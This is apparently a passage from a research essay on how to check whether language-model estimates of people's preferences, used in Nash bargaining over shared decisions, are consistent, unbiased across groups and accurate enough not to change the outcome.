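To pass the price test, a model must answer yes less often as the tax rises. At an income of 75,000 dollars, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered yes all 600 times in the first round, even when the tax was 3,000 dollars a year. GPT-4o mini answered yes 87% of the time at 3,000 dollars, compared with 8% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 0% for Claude Sonnet 5. Part of the failure may come from a habit of answering yes, and the researchers did not test whether swapping the order of the two options changed the results.

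The scope test requires a larger improvement to be valued at least as highly as a smaller one it contains. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o failed this test in five of eight comparisons of different areas. They gave a lower value to an improvement across the whole study region than to the same improvement in the household's own watershed, although the region contains that watershed and is about 25 times larger. The income test requires that values not fall as income rises, and they never fell in 69 comparisons.

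Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, the two newest models, passed every test that could be scored. Many of these passes were easy, because the survey couldn't measure values above 3,000 dollars. Sonnet 5's values were also about four times as high as people's, and Terra's were about six times as high. The table gives the figures for the household's own watershed at an income of 75,000 dollars. Level 1 is the natural state of the water and Level 6 is extreme degradation.

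| Improvement | People | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every area improves by one level | $316 | $1,155 | $1,623 |
| Every area reaches at least Level 3 | $217 | $1,220 | $1,184 |
| Every area reaches at least Level 2 | $492 | $1,808 | $3,156 |

Multiplying all of a person's values by the same positive number would not change a Nash bargain, but the ratio of Sonnet 5's values to the human ones is not constant. It is 3.7 in the first and last rows and 5.6 in the middle row. People valued the one-level improvement almost 50% more than the Level 3 minimum, while Sonnet 5 valued the two about equally. The scope test can't detect this difference, because neither policy contains the other and theory does not determine which should be worth more.

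The income test has the same weakness, because it checks only the direction of the change. The two newest models' values rose by 10% to 22% for each 10% rise in income, whereas studies of people usually find a rise well below 10%.

#### Advising a household or imitating a person

Alexander and Kling had the models in this study advise a household rather than imitate a named person, because that makes a failure easier to interpret. An adviser who recommends paying less for a larger improvement has made an error, while a person who would pay less for it may just have trouble with the question.

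What a failure means for an imputed utility depends on the target. Valuing the whole region below a part of it is almost certainly a mistake if the target is what Ana would endorse on reflection, but it might be an accurate prediction of what she would say. Survey respondents themselves gave slightly lower answers on average for the whole region than for their own watershed (300 dollars against 316 for the one-level improvement), though the difference is within the margin of error.

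Researchers can run a scope test without any prices. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best, and had models choose between each version and 30 fixed alternatives. A model with coherent preferences should never choose an outcome less often after it improves. GPT-5.4 met this standard in 41% of cases without reasoning and 59% with it, and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored higher, at 54% and 74%. The standard is strict, because one small dip across the seven versions counts as a failure. The study tested the models' own preferences, but the method would also suit imputed utilities. A researcher could describe a garden to the model, then add a water tap, then a tool shed, and check that Ana's estimated utility never falls.

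### The form of the question

A model can pass every test within one format and give very different values in another. Alexander and Kling also asked four of the models to name the highest tax the household should accept. Claude Haiku 4.5's typical answers ranged from 575 to 1,650 dollars a year, depending on the policy. When it gave yes-or-no advice for a household with a lower income, it had accepted a tax of 3,000 dollars every time. Letting the models reason before naming a figure multiplied Haiku's answers by 2.8 and GPT-4o's by 2.3.

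A system that acts for a user will usually infer values from choices and will often know something about the user's past. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, studied that situation with hotel rooms. Three models made 240 choices between two rooms that differed in price, view, floor, access to the hotel club and other features. The researchers estimated the weight of each feature and divided it by the weight of price to get a willingness to pay. Their human benchmark came from an earlier study of guests at a Hong Kong hotel.

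With no information about the user, the models valued club access at between 849 and 1,874 Hong Kong dollars a night, compared with 437 for the human guests. When the researchers added three past choices in which the user had taken the more expensive room, the value of club access rose 6.4-fold for Llama 3.3 70B, 8.5-fold for GPT-4o and about 10-fold for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

For Gemini, the estimated value of club access is about 8,500 Hong Kong dollars a night, although the most expensive room cost 3,200 and no two rooms differed in price by more than 1,600. A choice between such rooms could show that club access was worth more than 1,600, but not how much more. The estimate is so large because price had almost stopped affecting the model's choices, and dividing by a price weight close to zero gives a very large number.

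Some shift is reasonable, since a guest who always takes the expensive room probably cares less about money. But three choices are weak evidence for a tenfold change. The right change is hard to determine because the history didn't come from a real guest. In the human study, business travellers valued club access only about 25% more than leisure travellers did (513 against 411).

Descriptions of the user produced even stranger results. When the user was a business traveller whose company paid for everything, Gemini's value for club access was over 92,000 Hong Kong dollars, though ignoring price makes some sense when someone else is paying. When the user was a student on a tight budget, Gemini chose the cheaper room every time, so the researchers could not estimate any values. When they combined the business traveller with three expensive past choices, Gemini preferred higher prices, which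 made the estimated value of every amenity negative. A fitting step would still return numbers in that case, so a designer needs a rule for rejecting them.

The values also depended on how the rooms were described. When Reusens and colleagues removed the mention of breakfast and evening cocktails from the text about the club, its value fell by almost half for all three models. A longer description of the harbour view, with sunsets and famous people's boats, roughly doubled the view's value for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two. Some of this change is reasonable, because breakfast is worth something. The effect of room order is harder to justify. Swapping the two rooms lowered Llama's value for the view from 511 to 193 and raised GPT-4o's from 116 to 365, but barely changed Gemini's.

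The parties to a bargain often write the descriptions of the outcomes themselves, so a long and flattering account of one party's favourite clause might raise that clause's imputed utility for everyone. A simple precaution is to have the model value each clause in several orders and in several wordings that state the same facts, and to treat the spread in the resulting values as part of the uncertainty.

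### Simulated people who are too consistent

Psychologists can check whether answers fit together when a questionnaire has several questions on each trait, such as energy and dedication in a questionnaire about work. Across a group of people, answers about the same trait should correlate more strongly with one another than with answers about other traits. Factor analysis uses these correlations to group the questions, and an auditor can then compare the groupings in real and simulated answers.

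Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė did this with their 37 models and 263 Lithuanian employees. On a questionnaire about job performance, the simulated groupings had a similarity of 0.83 to the real ones, where 1 is a perfect match. Randomly shuffling the questions gave 0.37. On a questionnaire about engagement with work, the similarity was 0.86, but shuffling gave 0.76, and ten of the models did no better than chance.

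Traits were also less distinct in the simulated answers than in the real ones. In the simulated answers, 67% of trait pairs failed a standard test of whether two traits are distinct, compared with 33% in the real ones. Links between traits were often too strong as well. In the real data, people with better attitudes to change were more engaged, and more engaged people performed better. This indirect link between attitudes and performance had a strength of 0.16 in the real data, but between 0.69 and 1.19 in the answers from five models. A simple classifier could tell simulated employees from real ones almost perfectly, but it couldn't tell the answers generated by the Gaussian copula described earlier from real ones.

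Too much consistency is a particular danger for imputed utilities because the tests in this section reward it. Suppose a model concludes from an interview that Ana is community-minded. It may then give high utilities to the garden, the playground and every other shared use of the plot. These utilities would be consistent with one another even if Ana loves gardens and can't stand the noise of a playground.

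Newer models don't clearly do better. *Probable but Not Valid* repeats the audit with 47 text-generating models. In five of ten product lines, the newest release scored lower than an earlier one by more than random variation would explain, and it didn't score higher by that much in any line. However, the overall score can't rank the best models against real people. Against a sample of only 100 employees, a second sample of 100 real employees scored 0.79 on average, below the best model's 0.84.

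The same paper compares two ways of getting answers from GPT-6 Luna. When the model wrote its answers as text, the pattern of links between questions had a similarity of 0.57 to the human pattern. The similarity was 0.34 for a version that returned a probability for every point on the scale. The prompts also differed, and the two versions may use different underlying models, so the answer format isn't the only possible cause of the gap.

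*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) tested twins of particular people. Giving the twins more information about each person, especially information related to personality, helped them reproduce the links between personality traits and other measures. But the questions did not reflect the traits equally strongly in twins and humans in any comparison, and more than half of the questions differed significantly. A one-point difference between two twins' answers may therefore not mean the same thing as a one-point difference between two people's answers.

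The twins were also more rational than the people they represented. About 45% of real participants refused the vaccine described earlier, but the refusal rates of five models' twins ranged from 0.2% to 9.4%. Zhang and Ma checked 16 such effects in six models, and the models reproduced between 5 and 11 of them. The twins' answers about the vaccine are wrong as predictions of what those people would say, though someone who wants to know what people would endorse after thinking it over might prefer them.

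### What a consistent set of numbers proves

Any utility function passes both tests that Ford and colleagues derived. Suppose someone assigns item values at random, answers every question about one item with its random value, and answers every question about two offers with the difference between their surpluses. The chain test and the separate-values test then both hold exactly. Passing them shows that some set of values fits the answers, but gives no reason to think those values are Ana's.

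A model that gives everyone the average utilities would also pass, even if those averages described nobody. In the earlier example, the neighbours' averages are coherent, but neither Ana nor Ben has preferences anything like them.

The tests of price, scope and income are harder to pass by accident, but a model can pass them by following a rule of thumb. Suppose it always recommends accepting a tax of up to 2% of income to clean up the household's own watershed and up to 1% for a distant one, with higher limits for larger improvements. Its answers would vary correctly with price, distance, scope and income even if it never considered what this household wants from its river. Alexander and Kling raise this possibility, and add that models may have learned from published studies which answers pass such tests.

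Failing a test is more informative, but when the model is meant to represent a person, the failure may come from an error in the model or from an inconsistency in the person. Slovic's casino gamblers chose one bet and put a higher price on the other. A model that imitated them faithfully would fail a test comparing choices with prices, and a model that passed would be wrong about one of their answers. Ford and colleagues collected no human data, but they propose putting the same questions to the people whose preferences the model is estimating. The table shows how to read the result for Ana.

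| Ana's own answers | The model's answers | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Contradictory | The model has added errors of its own |
| Contradictory | Contradictory in the same places | The model may be predicting her well, but no single utility function fits either set of answers |
| Contradictory | Consistent | The model has resolved a conflict that she hasn't, and she should see how |
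| Consistent | Consistent | Consistency has nothing more to show, and the values themselves need comparing |

In the third case, the model's answer may be what Ana would settle on after thinking about it, or it may be an invention. She is the best person to judge which, although people sometimes approve answers that aren't theirs.

A test of consistency has to use the model's raw answers, from at least two kinds of question. Fitting a utility function turns contradictory answers into a consistent set of numbers, so a test of only the final numbers will find them consistent however badly the answers disagreed. The estimate should also show the disagreement. For the two flights in the example, that means reporting the second flight's gain as between 90 and 120 dollars instead of choosing a figure in the middle.

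## Are the errors different for different groups of people?

Researchers usually report these checks as averages over everyone tested. A good average can hide large errors about some people. If those people share an interest, they may fare worse than everyone else in a bargain.

An imputed utility can be wrong in three ways. Random error varies from person to person without a pattern, so it cancels out over a large group. Shared error is the same for everyone, as when a model overestimates the utility of a garden by 5 points for every resident of a street. Differential error varies in size or direction depending on a person's group.

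### How an average hides the error

Suppose 80% of a street's residents value a playground at 0.8 and the other 20% value it at 0.3, so the mean is 0.7. A model that gives everyone the mean is 0.1 too low for the majority and 0.4 too high for the minority, but its average error is zero:

0.8 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × (+0.4) = 0

Most studies of digital twins use an accuracy score that ignores the direction of errors, so errors can't cancel out. The overall score of 0.84 still looks respectable, but it combines 0.9 for the majority with 0.6 for the minority.

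When a model gives two groups their joint mean, each group's error is proportional to the other group's size. The minority's error is four times the majority's here, and would be 19 times the majority's if the minority made up only 5% of the street. A smaller minority has a larger error and less influence on the average that might reveal it.

Most models pull their predictions only part of the way towards the mean. If each prediction is halfway between the mean and the person's true value, the errors shrink to −0.05 and +0.2, but one is still four times the size of the other. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) report in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* that twins' answers in the mega-study varied less than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes.

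Models' answers can also lean towards one side of an issue. The twins' answers showed more willingness to pay higher taxes for everyone's health care, and more acceptance of hiring algorithms, than the answers of the people they represented. When a model's answers lean this way, its errors are smallest for people who already hold that view.

If the model knows which group a person belongs to, it may lean towards that group's supposed average. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) warns that simulations may exaggerate real differences between groups or portray a group's members as all alike. In its example, city planners cut back on digital outreach because a simulation shows conservative residents uniformly preferring paper forms. This kind of error most harms people who disagree with their own group.

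### Four measurements for each group

To find differential error, a researcher needs each person's own answer paired with the model's estimate of it. She then calculates four things for each group:

1. The mean error is the average of the imputed value minus the person's own. It needs calculating for each outcome, because overvaluing the garden can cancel undervaluing parking.
2. The slope comes from a line that predicts people's values from the imputed ones. With a slope of 1, two people whom the model puts 10 points apart really are 10 points apart on average. With a slope of 2 they are 20 points apart, so the model understates their differences.
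3. The ratio of spreads is the standard deviation of the imputed values divided by that of people's own values.
4. The last measurement compares the model's accuracy with the group's own retest ceiling.

The slope multiplied by the ratio of spreads equals the correlation between imputed and human values. If the slope is 1, a narrow spread is sensible because the model has little information about the people. In the mega-study as a whole, the correlation of about 0.21 and the spread of 63% that Ahn and colleagues found imply a slope of roughly a third. On average, people whose twins were 10 points apart were only about 3 points apart themselves. The twins' answers therefore varied more than the information available about each person justified, even though they varied less than real people's answers.

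Here are made-up results for two groups who rated a garden from 0 to 100.

| Measurement | Long-standing residents | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 0 | +8 |
| Slope | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Ratio of spreads | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Correlation | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Retest correlation | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Best possible correlation | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Correlation as a share of the best possible | 75% | 67% |

The correlation is lower for newcomers (0.4, against 0.6), but most of the gap disappears when each group is compared with its own ceiling, because newcomers are less consistent. The more serious problems are that the model overvalues the garden for newcomers by 8 points and that its estimates differ between newcomers only half as much as its information supports.

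The 8 points would be harmless, however, if the model overvalued every outcome, including the empty plot, by the same amount. The researcher should therefore calculate errors on gains as well as ratings.

### When the human answers differ in quality

Suppose retired residents repeat their own yes-or-no answers 90% of the time and students 70% of the time. By the earlier calculation, their ceilings are about 95% and 82%, so a 13-point gap in the model's scores could come entirely from how consistently each group answers. Equal scores can also mislead, because a model that scores 80% for both groups is about 2 points below the ceiling for students and 15 points below it for retired residents.

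Some evidence suggests that groups differ in consistency. Fedyk, Kakhbod and colleagues (2025), in *AI and Perception Biases in Investments*, asked 1,272 Americans to compare stocks, bonds and cash in pairs. An ordering is transitive if someone who prefers stocks to bonds and bonds to cash also prefers stocks to cash. 84.4% of people's orderings were transitive, compared with 98.7% of GPT-4's. Violations were more common among women, and most came from people who were indifferent between at least two options, often because they knew little about investing. Comparing the model's raw accuracy for men and women would partly measure this difference in financial knowledge.

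Groups can also use a scale differently. If older residents write 5 when they like an idea and younger residents write 7, a model that predicts 6 for everyone will seem to overrate the older group and underrate the younger one, even if both groups like the idea equally.

Psychologists check for this with tests of measurement invariance, which use several questions about the same subject. They assume that each answer has this form:

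answer = intercept + loading × feeling + noise

The loading is how much the answer changes when the feeling increases by one step, and the intercept is the answer that someone with a neutral feeling would give. The researcher fits the formula to both groups, first with separate loadings and intercepts and then with shared ones, and checks whether sharing them makes the fit clearly worse. If the loadings differ, a one-point gap in answers doesn't reflect the same difference in feeling in both groups. If the intercepts differ, the groups' mean errors aren't comparable.

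These tests would not detect that a group adds two points to every answer, because the formula would still fit well with the same numbers for every group and would count the extra points as stronger feelings.

Anchoring vignettes can reveal whether groups use a rating scale differently. Everyone reads the same description of an invented person, such as a Mrs Novak who would like a garden and would spend one afternoon a month looking after it. They rate how much she wants the garden, and then how much they want it themselves. If older residents rate Mrs Novak at 4 and younger residents rate her at 6, the two groups are using the scale differently. An older resident who rates herself 5 then wants the garden more than Mrs Novak does, while a younger resident with the same rating wants it less. The researcher can check whether the model also ranks the older resident above Mrs Novak and the younger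 one below her.

The method assumes that people rate Mrs Novak on the same scale they use for themselves, and that both groups understand the description of her in the same way. The second assumption is doubtful if the groups live very differently. A parent with two jobs may see giving up one afternoon a month as a sign of real devotion.

Comparing the model with paid choices avoids rating scales, but survey answers may track such choices better in some places than in others. Kosfeld, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences with Behavioral Experiments and Surveys Across the Globe*, tested items from the Global Preference Survey on almost 2,000 people in China, Colombia, Iran, Kenya and the United States. Many items correlated with paid choices, but the correlations varied in strength and were not always large. So a model that seems less accurate in one country may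 have been scored against survey answers that track paid choices less closely there.

### What studies have found by group

In the studies so far, politics and religion tend to produce larger gaps than gender and age. Hu and colleagues compared how well models predict the answers of a whole population with how well they predict those of one group within it. On their scale, where the best model scored about 41 out of 100, scores fell by these amounts:

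| What defined the group | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Religious practice | 9.9 |
| Political affiliation or ideology | 5.0 |
| Religion | 4.8 |
| Income or social standing | 4.5 |
| Education | 2.6 |
| Age | 1.5 |
| Gender | 1.2 |

These figures are probably an upper limit, because the researchers chose the questions on which groups differed most, and the models are now old. But a bargain is likely to concern the questions on which groups differ, and many conflicts divide people by religion or politics.

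Peng and colleagues found a similar pattern for individuals in the mega-study. They calculated each twin's accuracy across all outcomes and trained XGBoost to predict it from 61 indicators of the person's background. Twins were more accurate for people with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance, and for people with more education and higher incomes. We would expect the result for moderates from any model that leans towards the middle, if moderates also give more middling answers. The gaps by education and income are harder to explain that way. Peng and colleagues suggest that the training data may represent some groups better, but less educated people may also answer less consistently. We can't separate the two explanations without a retest, which the mega-study lacks.

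In other studies, the gaps between groups were small, but the models still represented people with unusual views poorly. *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins in Simulating Health Care* (2025) compared twins with a human sample on trust in the health care system. The twins broadly reproduced the human patterns for gender and age, but their answers were too concentrated, and they reproduced minority attitudes and extreme responses poorly. An audit by gender and age alone would not have shown the errors for the patients who distrust doctors most.

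Fedyk and colleagues found that GPT-4's ratings of stocks, bonds and cash were biased toward those of young high earners, and that adding demographic information largely removed this bias. Without that information, the ratings most resembled young high earners' in 83% of 150 runs, although that group makes up less than 30% of the population. When they told the model whether the person was a man or a woman, and whether the person's age and income were above or below the median, its average ratings for the resulting eight groups correlated 0.73 with people's.

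That correlation covers 24 averages, three for each group, so some of it may come from differences between stocks, bonds and cash that every group agrees on. The model also got the direction of the group differences right, which is better evidence. For example, men rated stocks higher than women did, and older people rated cash higher than younger people did. But these are group averages, so they don't show whether the model can recognise a young man who dislikes stocks. Kinzinger and Hartmann report that, in a different setting, Brand and colleagues found that GPT could not meaningfully reflect differences in preference between demographic groups.

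The largest comparison of countries, *Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences*, had eight models predict the risk-taking, patience, altruism, trust and other preferences of about 70,000 people in 74 countries from each person's demographics, location and language. The models captured many of the differences by gender, age and cognitive ability, but did poorly on differences between countries. How well they matched a country varied with its economic development and digital infrastructure, but not with its population or number of internet users. For trust, the predictions correlated positively with people's answers in about half of the countries, which is no better than chance.

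Knowing someone's country is also not enough to predict their preferences well. According to *The Nature and Predictive Power of Preferences*, which presents the original human survey of 80,000 people, preferences vary even more between individuals than between countries.

Interviews may narrow the gaps between groups. Park and colleagues reported in the first version of their study that accuracy differed less between racial and ideological groups when simulations used interviews than when they used demographic descriptions. This makes sense because a simulation built from demographics makes its errors about people who are atypical of their demographic profile. But an overall gain in accuracy doesn't show that the gaps have narrowed. In the current version, interviews added 9 points of accuracy over demographics, which could also happen if 80% of people gained 11 points and the other 20%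 gained almost nothing.

### Changing only the label

Another test needs no human answers. The researcher takes Ana's interview, changes one detail that marks her group, such as her religion, and asks the model for her utilities again. The model's answers vary from run to run, so the researcher should compare any change in the utilities with the changes that come from repeating the original prompt and from altering a neutral detail, such as the name of Ana's street.

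A change in the utilities is not always an error. If Ana never mentioned gardens, the average view of people like her is a reasonable first guess, and that average may differ between groups. If she said she would give up her parking space for a garden, her religion should make almost no difference. The researcher should therefore test outcomes that Ana discussed separately from those she didn't.

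Participants in the study behind the *Atlas of Implicit Bias* sometimes accepted familiar stereotypes and questioned unfamiliar ones when judging which changes looked realistic. The paper advises against tuning simulations only to such judgements.

A model can pass the label test and still make much larger errors for some groups than for others. Suppose it ignores every label and treats everyone as a young high earner, as GPT-4 did by default in the investment study. Changing the label then doesn't change its answers, so it passes the test, but it assigns a retired cleaner the same taste for stocks as a young lawyer.

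Leaving out the group label does not solve the problem either, because models can guess it. Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *The Personality Trap*, gave five older models answers to a personality questionnaire and asked them to describe the person, including details such as gender, race and politics. GPT-4o described 99% of these people as white and about 0.1% as conservative. GPT-3.5 described 91% as women, compared with 26% for GPT-4o. When the researchers altered the answers to raise the score for psychoticism, one of the questionnaire's three personality traits, the share of people GPT-4o described as non-binary rose from 29% to 89%. The original answers came from simulated people, so there are no true shares to compare these with. But the rise shows that a model can assign someone to a group based on answers that never mention one.

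The test itself can introduce errors. Amidei and colleagues cite research showing that models' portrayals become less accurate when a profile combines traits that rarely occur together. If a researcher changes Ana's religion but keeps her account of singing in the church choir, the model may react to the odd combination instead of the new religion. They also cite evidence that small changes in how a prompt assigns a role can alter portrayals, especially of marginalised groups, so the researcher should try several wordings.

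Language can act as a label too. Song and colleagues prompted two models in English and in Chinese to predict lottery choices in Hong Kong and Nanjing. The predictions were less accurate in Chinese, even though Chinese was closer to the respondents' everyday language. If two sides of a conflict give interviews in different languages, the estimates for one side could be worse for that reason alone. Translating some interviews in both directions would test this.

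### How many people a test needs

Group comparisons need far more people than an overall average does. For two groups of equal size, the standard formula is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / gap²

SD is the standard deviation of the errors, and the gap is the smallest difference in mean error that the researcher wants to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the power) of detecting a gap of that size. With an SD of 25 points and a gap of 5, the result is 2 × 7.84 × 625 / 25 = 392. Halving the gap requires four times as many people because the gap is squared.

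| Gap in mean error | People per group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 98 |
| 5 points | 392 |
| 2.5 points | 1,568 |

Differences are harder to detect when one group is a small minority. If the minority makes up 10% of a random sample, detecting a gap of 5 points takes about 2,180 people in total, compared with 784 when the groups are equal. Recruiting extra members of the minority is much cheaper than enlarging the whole sample. With fewer than 196 people from the minority, no number of people from the majority is enough.

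Asking each person several questions reduces the number of people needed. If each person rates ten outcomes and the errors on any two of them have a correlation of 0.2, averaging each person's errors cuts the requirement from 392 to about 110 people per group. But the test then concerns the average over all ten outcomes, where errors about gardens and parking can cancel.

Existing studies often fall well short of these numbers. Song and colleagues had valid data from 64 people in Sydney and 101 in Dhaka. With the same standard deviation, a comparison between those cities could reliably detect only gaps of about 11 points or more. The Dhaka sample was also entirely male and mostly taxi drivers, so a gap between the cities could be due to occupation.

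When a test finds no significant gap between groups, the researcher should report which gap sizes the data can rule out. With 100 people in each group and identical mean errors, the 95% confidence interval for the gap still runs from −7 to +7 points.

### Groups that are hard to test

An error can affect a combination of groups without showing up in any one group separately. Suppose this table shows the model's mean error about the garden for a street with equal numbers of people in each cell.

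| | Tenants | Owners |
|---|---|---|
| Women | +10 | −10 |
| Men | −10 | +10 |

Positive and negative errors can cancel within a group, so a model can have a mean error of zero for women, men, tenants and owners and still be off by 10 points for everyone. Testing every combination of characteristics quickly becomes impractical. Two genders, four age bands and five religions make 40 groups, which would require 15,680 people at 392 per group. Hu and colleagues tested one characteristic at a time because combining characteristics left too few people for reliable results, though they note that biases often emerge in those combinations.

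Statisticians often pull estimates for small groups towards the average of the larger ones. This makes the estimates steadier, but it could understate the error for a small group that really is unusual, which is the same mistake the audit is meant to detect.

Testing many groups also produces false alarms. Even if a model's errors did not differ between groups, testing each of the mega-study's 61 indicators at the 5% level would flag about three on average. Dividing the threshold by 61 fixes this, but detecting a 5-point gap then takes about 880 people per group instead of 392. A researcher can avoid much of this increase by choosing a few groups in advance, starting with the parties to the bargain.

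Some groups don't match any standard demographic category. The 20% of residents who value the playground at 0.3 might include people of every age, income and religion who all work night shifts and sleep during the day. To find such groups, the researcher can train a program on half of the people to predict the model's errors from everything in their interviews, then check on the other half whether the model's errors are larger for the groups the program found.

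She could also group people by their answers, but this can make an accurate model look biased. Suppose the average rating of the playground is 60, and she selects people who rated it 30. Some of them rated it lower that day than they usually would. With a retest correlation of 0.61, their stable rating is about 42 on average, so even a perfect model would seem to overrate the playground by 12 points for them. She can avoid this by selecting people by their first answer and measuring the errors against their second.

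No calculation can recover people who are missing from the data. Abdel Haq and colleagues weighted their respondents to match a government survey, and dropped those with missing details or answers that had no equivalent in that survey. Dropping them reduced the sample from 3,050 to 2,907. Fedyk and colleagues sorted people into groups of men and women, which left no group for the 2.3% who described themselves as non-binary or third gender. The 74-country comparison covered only people who had answered in their country's most common survey language, which left 288 of the 1,000 original respondents in Rwanda.

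Weighting can correct for a group that is underrepresented in the validation sample, but not for one that is missing from it. If a bargain covers people who speak a minority language and the sample includes none of them, the model's error for them is unknown, even if its average error is low. Someone has to interview at least some of them in their own language and compare their answers with the estimates before the bargain relies on them.

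## Do the errors change the collective decision?

Many different sets of utilities lead to the same choice in a bargain. In the neighbours' bargain over the empty plot, the playground is the Nash choice whether Ben's gain from a garden is 1, 2 or 3. So even when a researcher can't verify the utilities, she can often find out whether their errors are large enough to change the choice.

### How an error moves the Nash product

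Let g₁ and g₂ be two people's true gains from an outcome, and e₁ and e₂ the errors in the model's estimates. The estimated product is:

(g₁ + e₁) × (g₂ + e₂) = g₁g₂ × (1 + e₁/g₁) × (1 + e₂/g₂)

Multiplying out the last two brackets gives 1 + e₁/g₁ + e₂/g₂, plus the term e₁e₂/(g₁g₂), which is very small when the errors are small compared with the gains. So, to a first approximation:

relative change in the product ≈ e₁/g₁ + e₂/g₂

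If a rule multiplies people's gains, an error in one person's gain changes the product by a fraction equal to the error divided by her true gain, and the same holds for each additional person. On a scale from 0 to 1, an error of 0.05 changes the product by 50% if she gains 0.1, but by only about 6% if she gains 0.8. Under a rule that adds utilities, the error would change the total by 0.05 in both cases.

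People who stand to gain little need the most accurate estimates but may well get the least accurate ones. Models tend to pull estimates towards the average, so someone who would gain 0.1 might get an estimate of 0.4. Nash's rule normally protects that person, because one small gain keeps the product of everyone's gains small. An estimate of 0.4 makes the product four times too large and removes most of the protection. If the model instead puts a small gain just below zero, Nash's rule excludes the outcome, because it appears to leave that person worse off than no agreement.

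Errors that cancel in an average don't fully cancel in a product. Suppose two people would each gain 0.1, and the model estimates 0.05 for one and 0.15 for the other. The average is right, but the product is 0.0075 instead of 0.01, which is 25% too low. If both gained 0.8, errors of the same size would lower the product by only 0.4%.

The disagreement point needs particular care because an error there affects every gain. Suppose Ben enjoys the quiet of the empty plot, so it is worth 1 to him instead of 0. His gains from the garden, playground and parking fall from 2, 6 and 10 to 1, 5 and 9. The garden's product halves, while the playground's falls by 17% and parking's by 10%. The playground still wins, but if the products were closer, this error could change the result.

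### How large an error would change the choice?

The simplest check is to change one number at a time until another outcome ties with the winner. The playground's product is 36, against 18 for the garden and 10 for parking.

| Number | Estimate | Value at which the playground ties | Error needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's gain from the garden | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Ana's gain from parking | 1 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
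| Ana's gain from the playground | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Ben's gain from the playground | 6 | 3 | 3 |

No error in Ana's gain from the garden or Ben's gain from parking could change the choice by itself, because the gain would have to exceed the top of the ten-point scale.

Digital twins in the mega-study were off by about a quarter of the scale on average, or 2.5 points here, so errors of this size are realistic. Smaller errors can also change the decision if several numbers are wrong at once. If both neighbours' gains from the garden were 0.8 points higher and both their gains from the playground 0.8 points lower, the garden would win narrowly. But it is unlikely that all four errors would favour the garden, so the researcher also needs to know how likely the decision is to change.

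### Simulating the decision

A simulation can estimate that probability from the errors the model made about real people:

1. The researcher collects people's own utilities and the model's estimates in a validation sample that includes every group in the bargain. She measures the errors separately for each group.
2. For each party to the bargain, she draws a plausible set of true utilities. She starts from the model's estimates, corrects them for the group's mean error and slope, and adds the remaining errors of one randomly chosen person from that group. Using one person's errors for all the outcomes preserves any link between them, such as a tendency to underrate both the garden and the playground.
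3. She recomputes the choice with the drawn utilities.
4. After repeating this 10,000 times or so, she reports how often the choice changed, and what each party would gain or lose if the original choice went ahead anyway.

In a small example, suppose three numbers (both neighbours' gains from the playground and Ben's gain from the garden) are each wrong by 2 points, upwards or downwards with equal probability. That makes eight equally likely cases. In four of them, Ben gains nothing from the garden, so its product is zero and the playground wins. In the other four, he gains 4 and the garden's product is 36.

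| Ana's gain from the playground | Ben's gain from the playground | Playground's product | Nash choice | Effect on Ana of building the playground | Effect on Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 16 | Garden | Loses 5 | None |
| 4 | 8 | 32 | Garden | Loses 5 | Gains 4 |
| 8 | 4 | 32 | Garden | Loses 1 | None |
| 8 | 8 | 64 | Playground | None | None |

The choice changes in three of the eight cases. Ana bears all the losses, even though the garden can only win if the model has underestimated Ben's gain from it. In the second row, the two products are close (32 and 36), so the playground is nearly as good as the garden by Nash's standard. But if it is built, Ana loses 5 points and Ben gains 4. The report therefore needs to include each person's losses as well as how often the choice changes.

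The simulation also shows which questions to ask next. If Ben confirms that he would gain 2 from the garden, the garden's product is 18, and it wins in only one of the four remaining cases, when the playground's product is 16. His answer cuts the chance of a changed decision from 38% to 25%, provided he has no reason to misreport his gain.

#### Where the plausible utilities come from

The variation among simulated people is usually too narrow to use as the range of plausible utilities, though doing so would be cheaper than collecting a validation sample. It was too narrow in the mega-study, and Ahn and colleagues found that the typical spread of predictions was only 58% of the human spread in Twin-2K-500 and 49% in SocSci210, though it was 99% in ANES. The predictions also had the wrong shape. Human answers to some questions are lopsided, with most people at one end and a few far away. In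 the mega-study, the lopsidedness of the predictions correlated only 0.40 with that of people's answers. When the researchers squeezed the human answers to the same mean and spread as the predictions, the correlation was 0.75, so the narrow spread doesn't explain most of the mismatch. This is a good reason to draw from the errors measured on real people instead of assuming a bell curve.

With many parties, errors shared by a whole group matter more than individual ones. If a bargain covers 1,000 tenants, their individual errors largely average out, but an overestimate of every tenant's gain does not. The validation sample only estimates that shared error, and the researcher can account for this uncertainty by resampling it with replacement at the start of each repetition.

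The options also affect how often the choice changes. The Nash product and the sum of utilities disagreed in 17% of the scenarios that Moore and colleagues generated at random, but in only 0.8% when the gains were limited to 1, 51 or 101. A result from invented scenarios is therefore weak evidence about a particular negotiation, and the simulation should use the agreements the parties are actually considering.

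#### Comparing two versions of the same bargain

The researcher can also skip modelling the errors. She pairs up people from the validation sample, runs a bargain for each pair with their own utilities and again with the imputed ones, and counts how often the choices differ.

This count needs baselines, just as a holdout score does. If the choices differ for 30% of pairs, but people's own answers from two interviews a few weeks apart produce different choices for 25% of pairs, the model is almost as good as a second interview. If giving everyone the average utilities also produces a different choice for 30% of pairs, the model's information about individuals hasn't improved the decisions.

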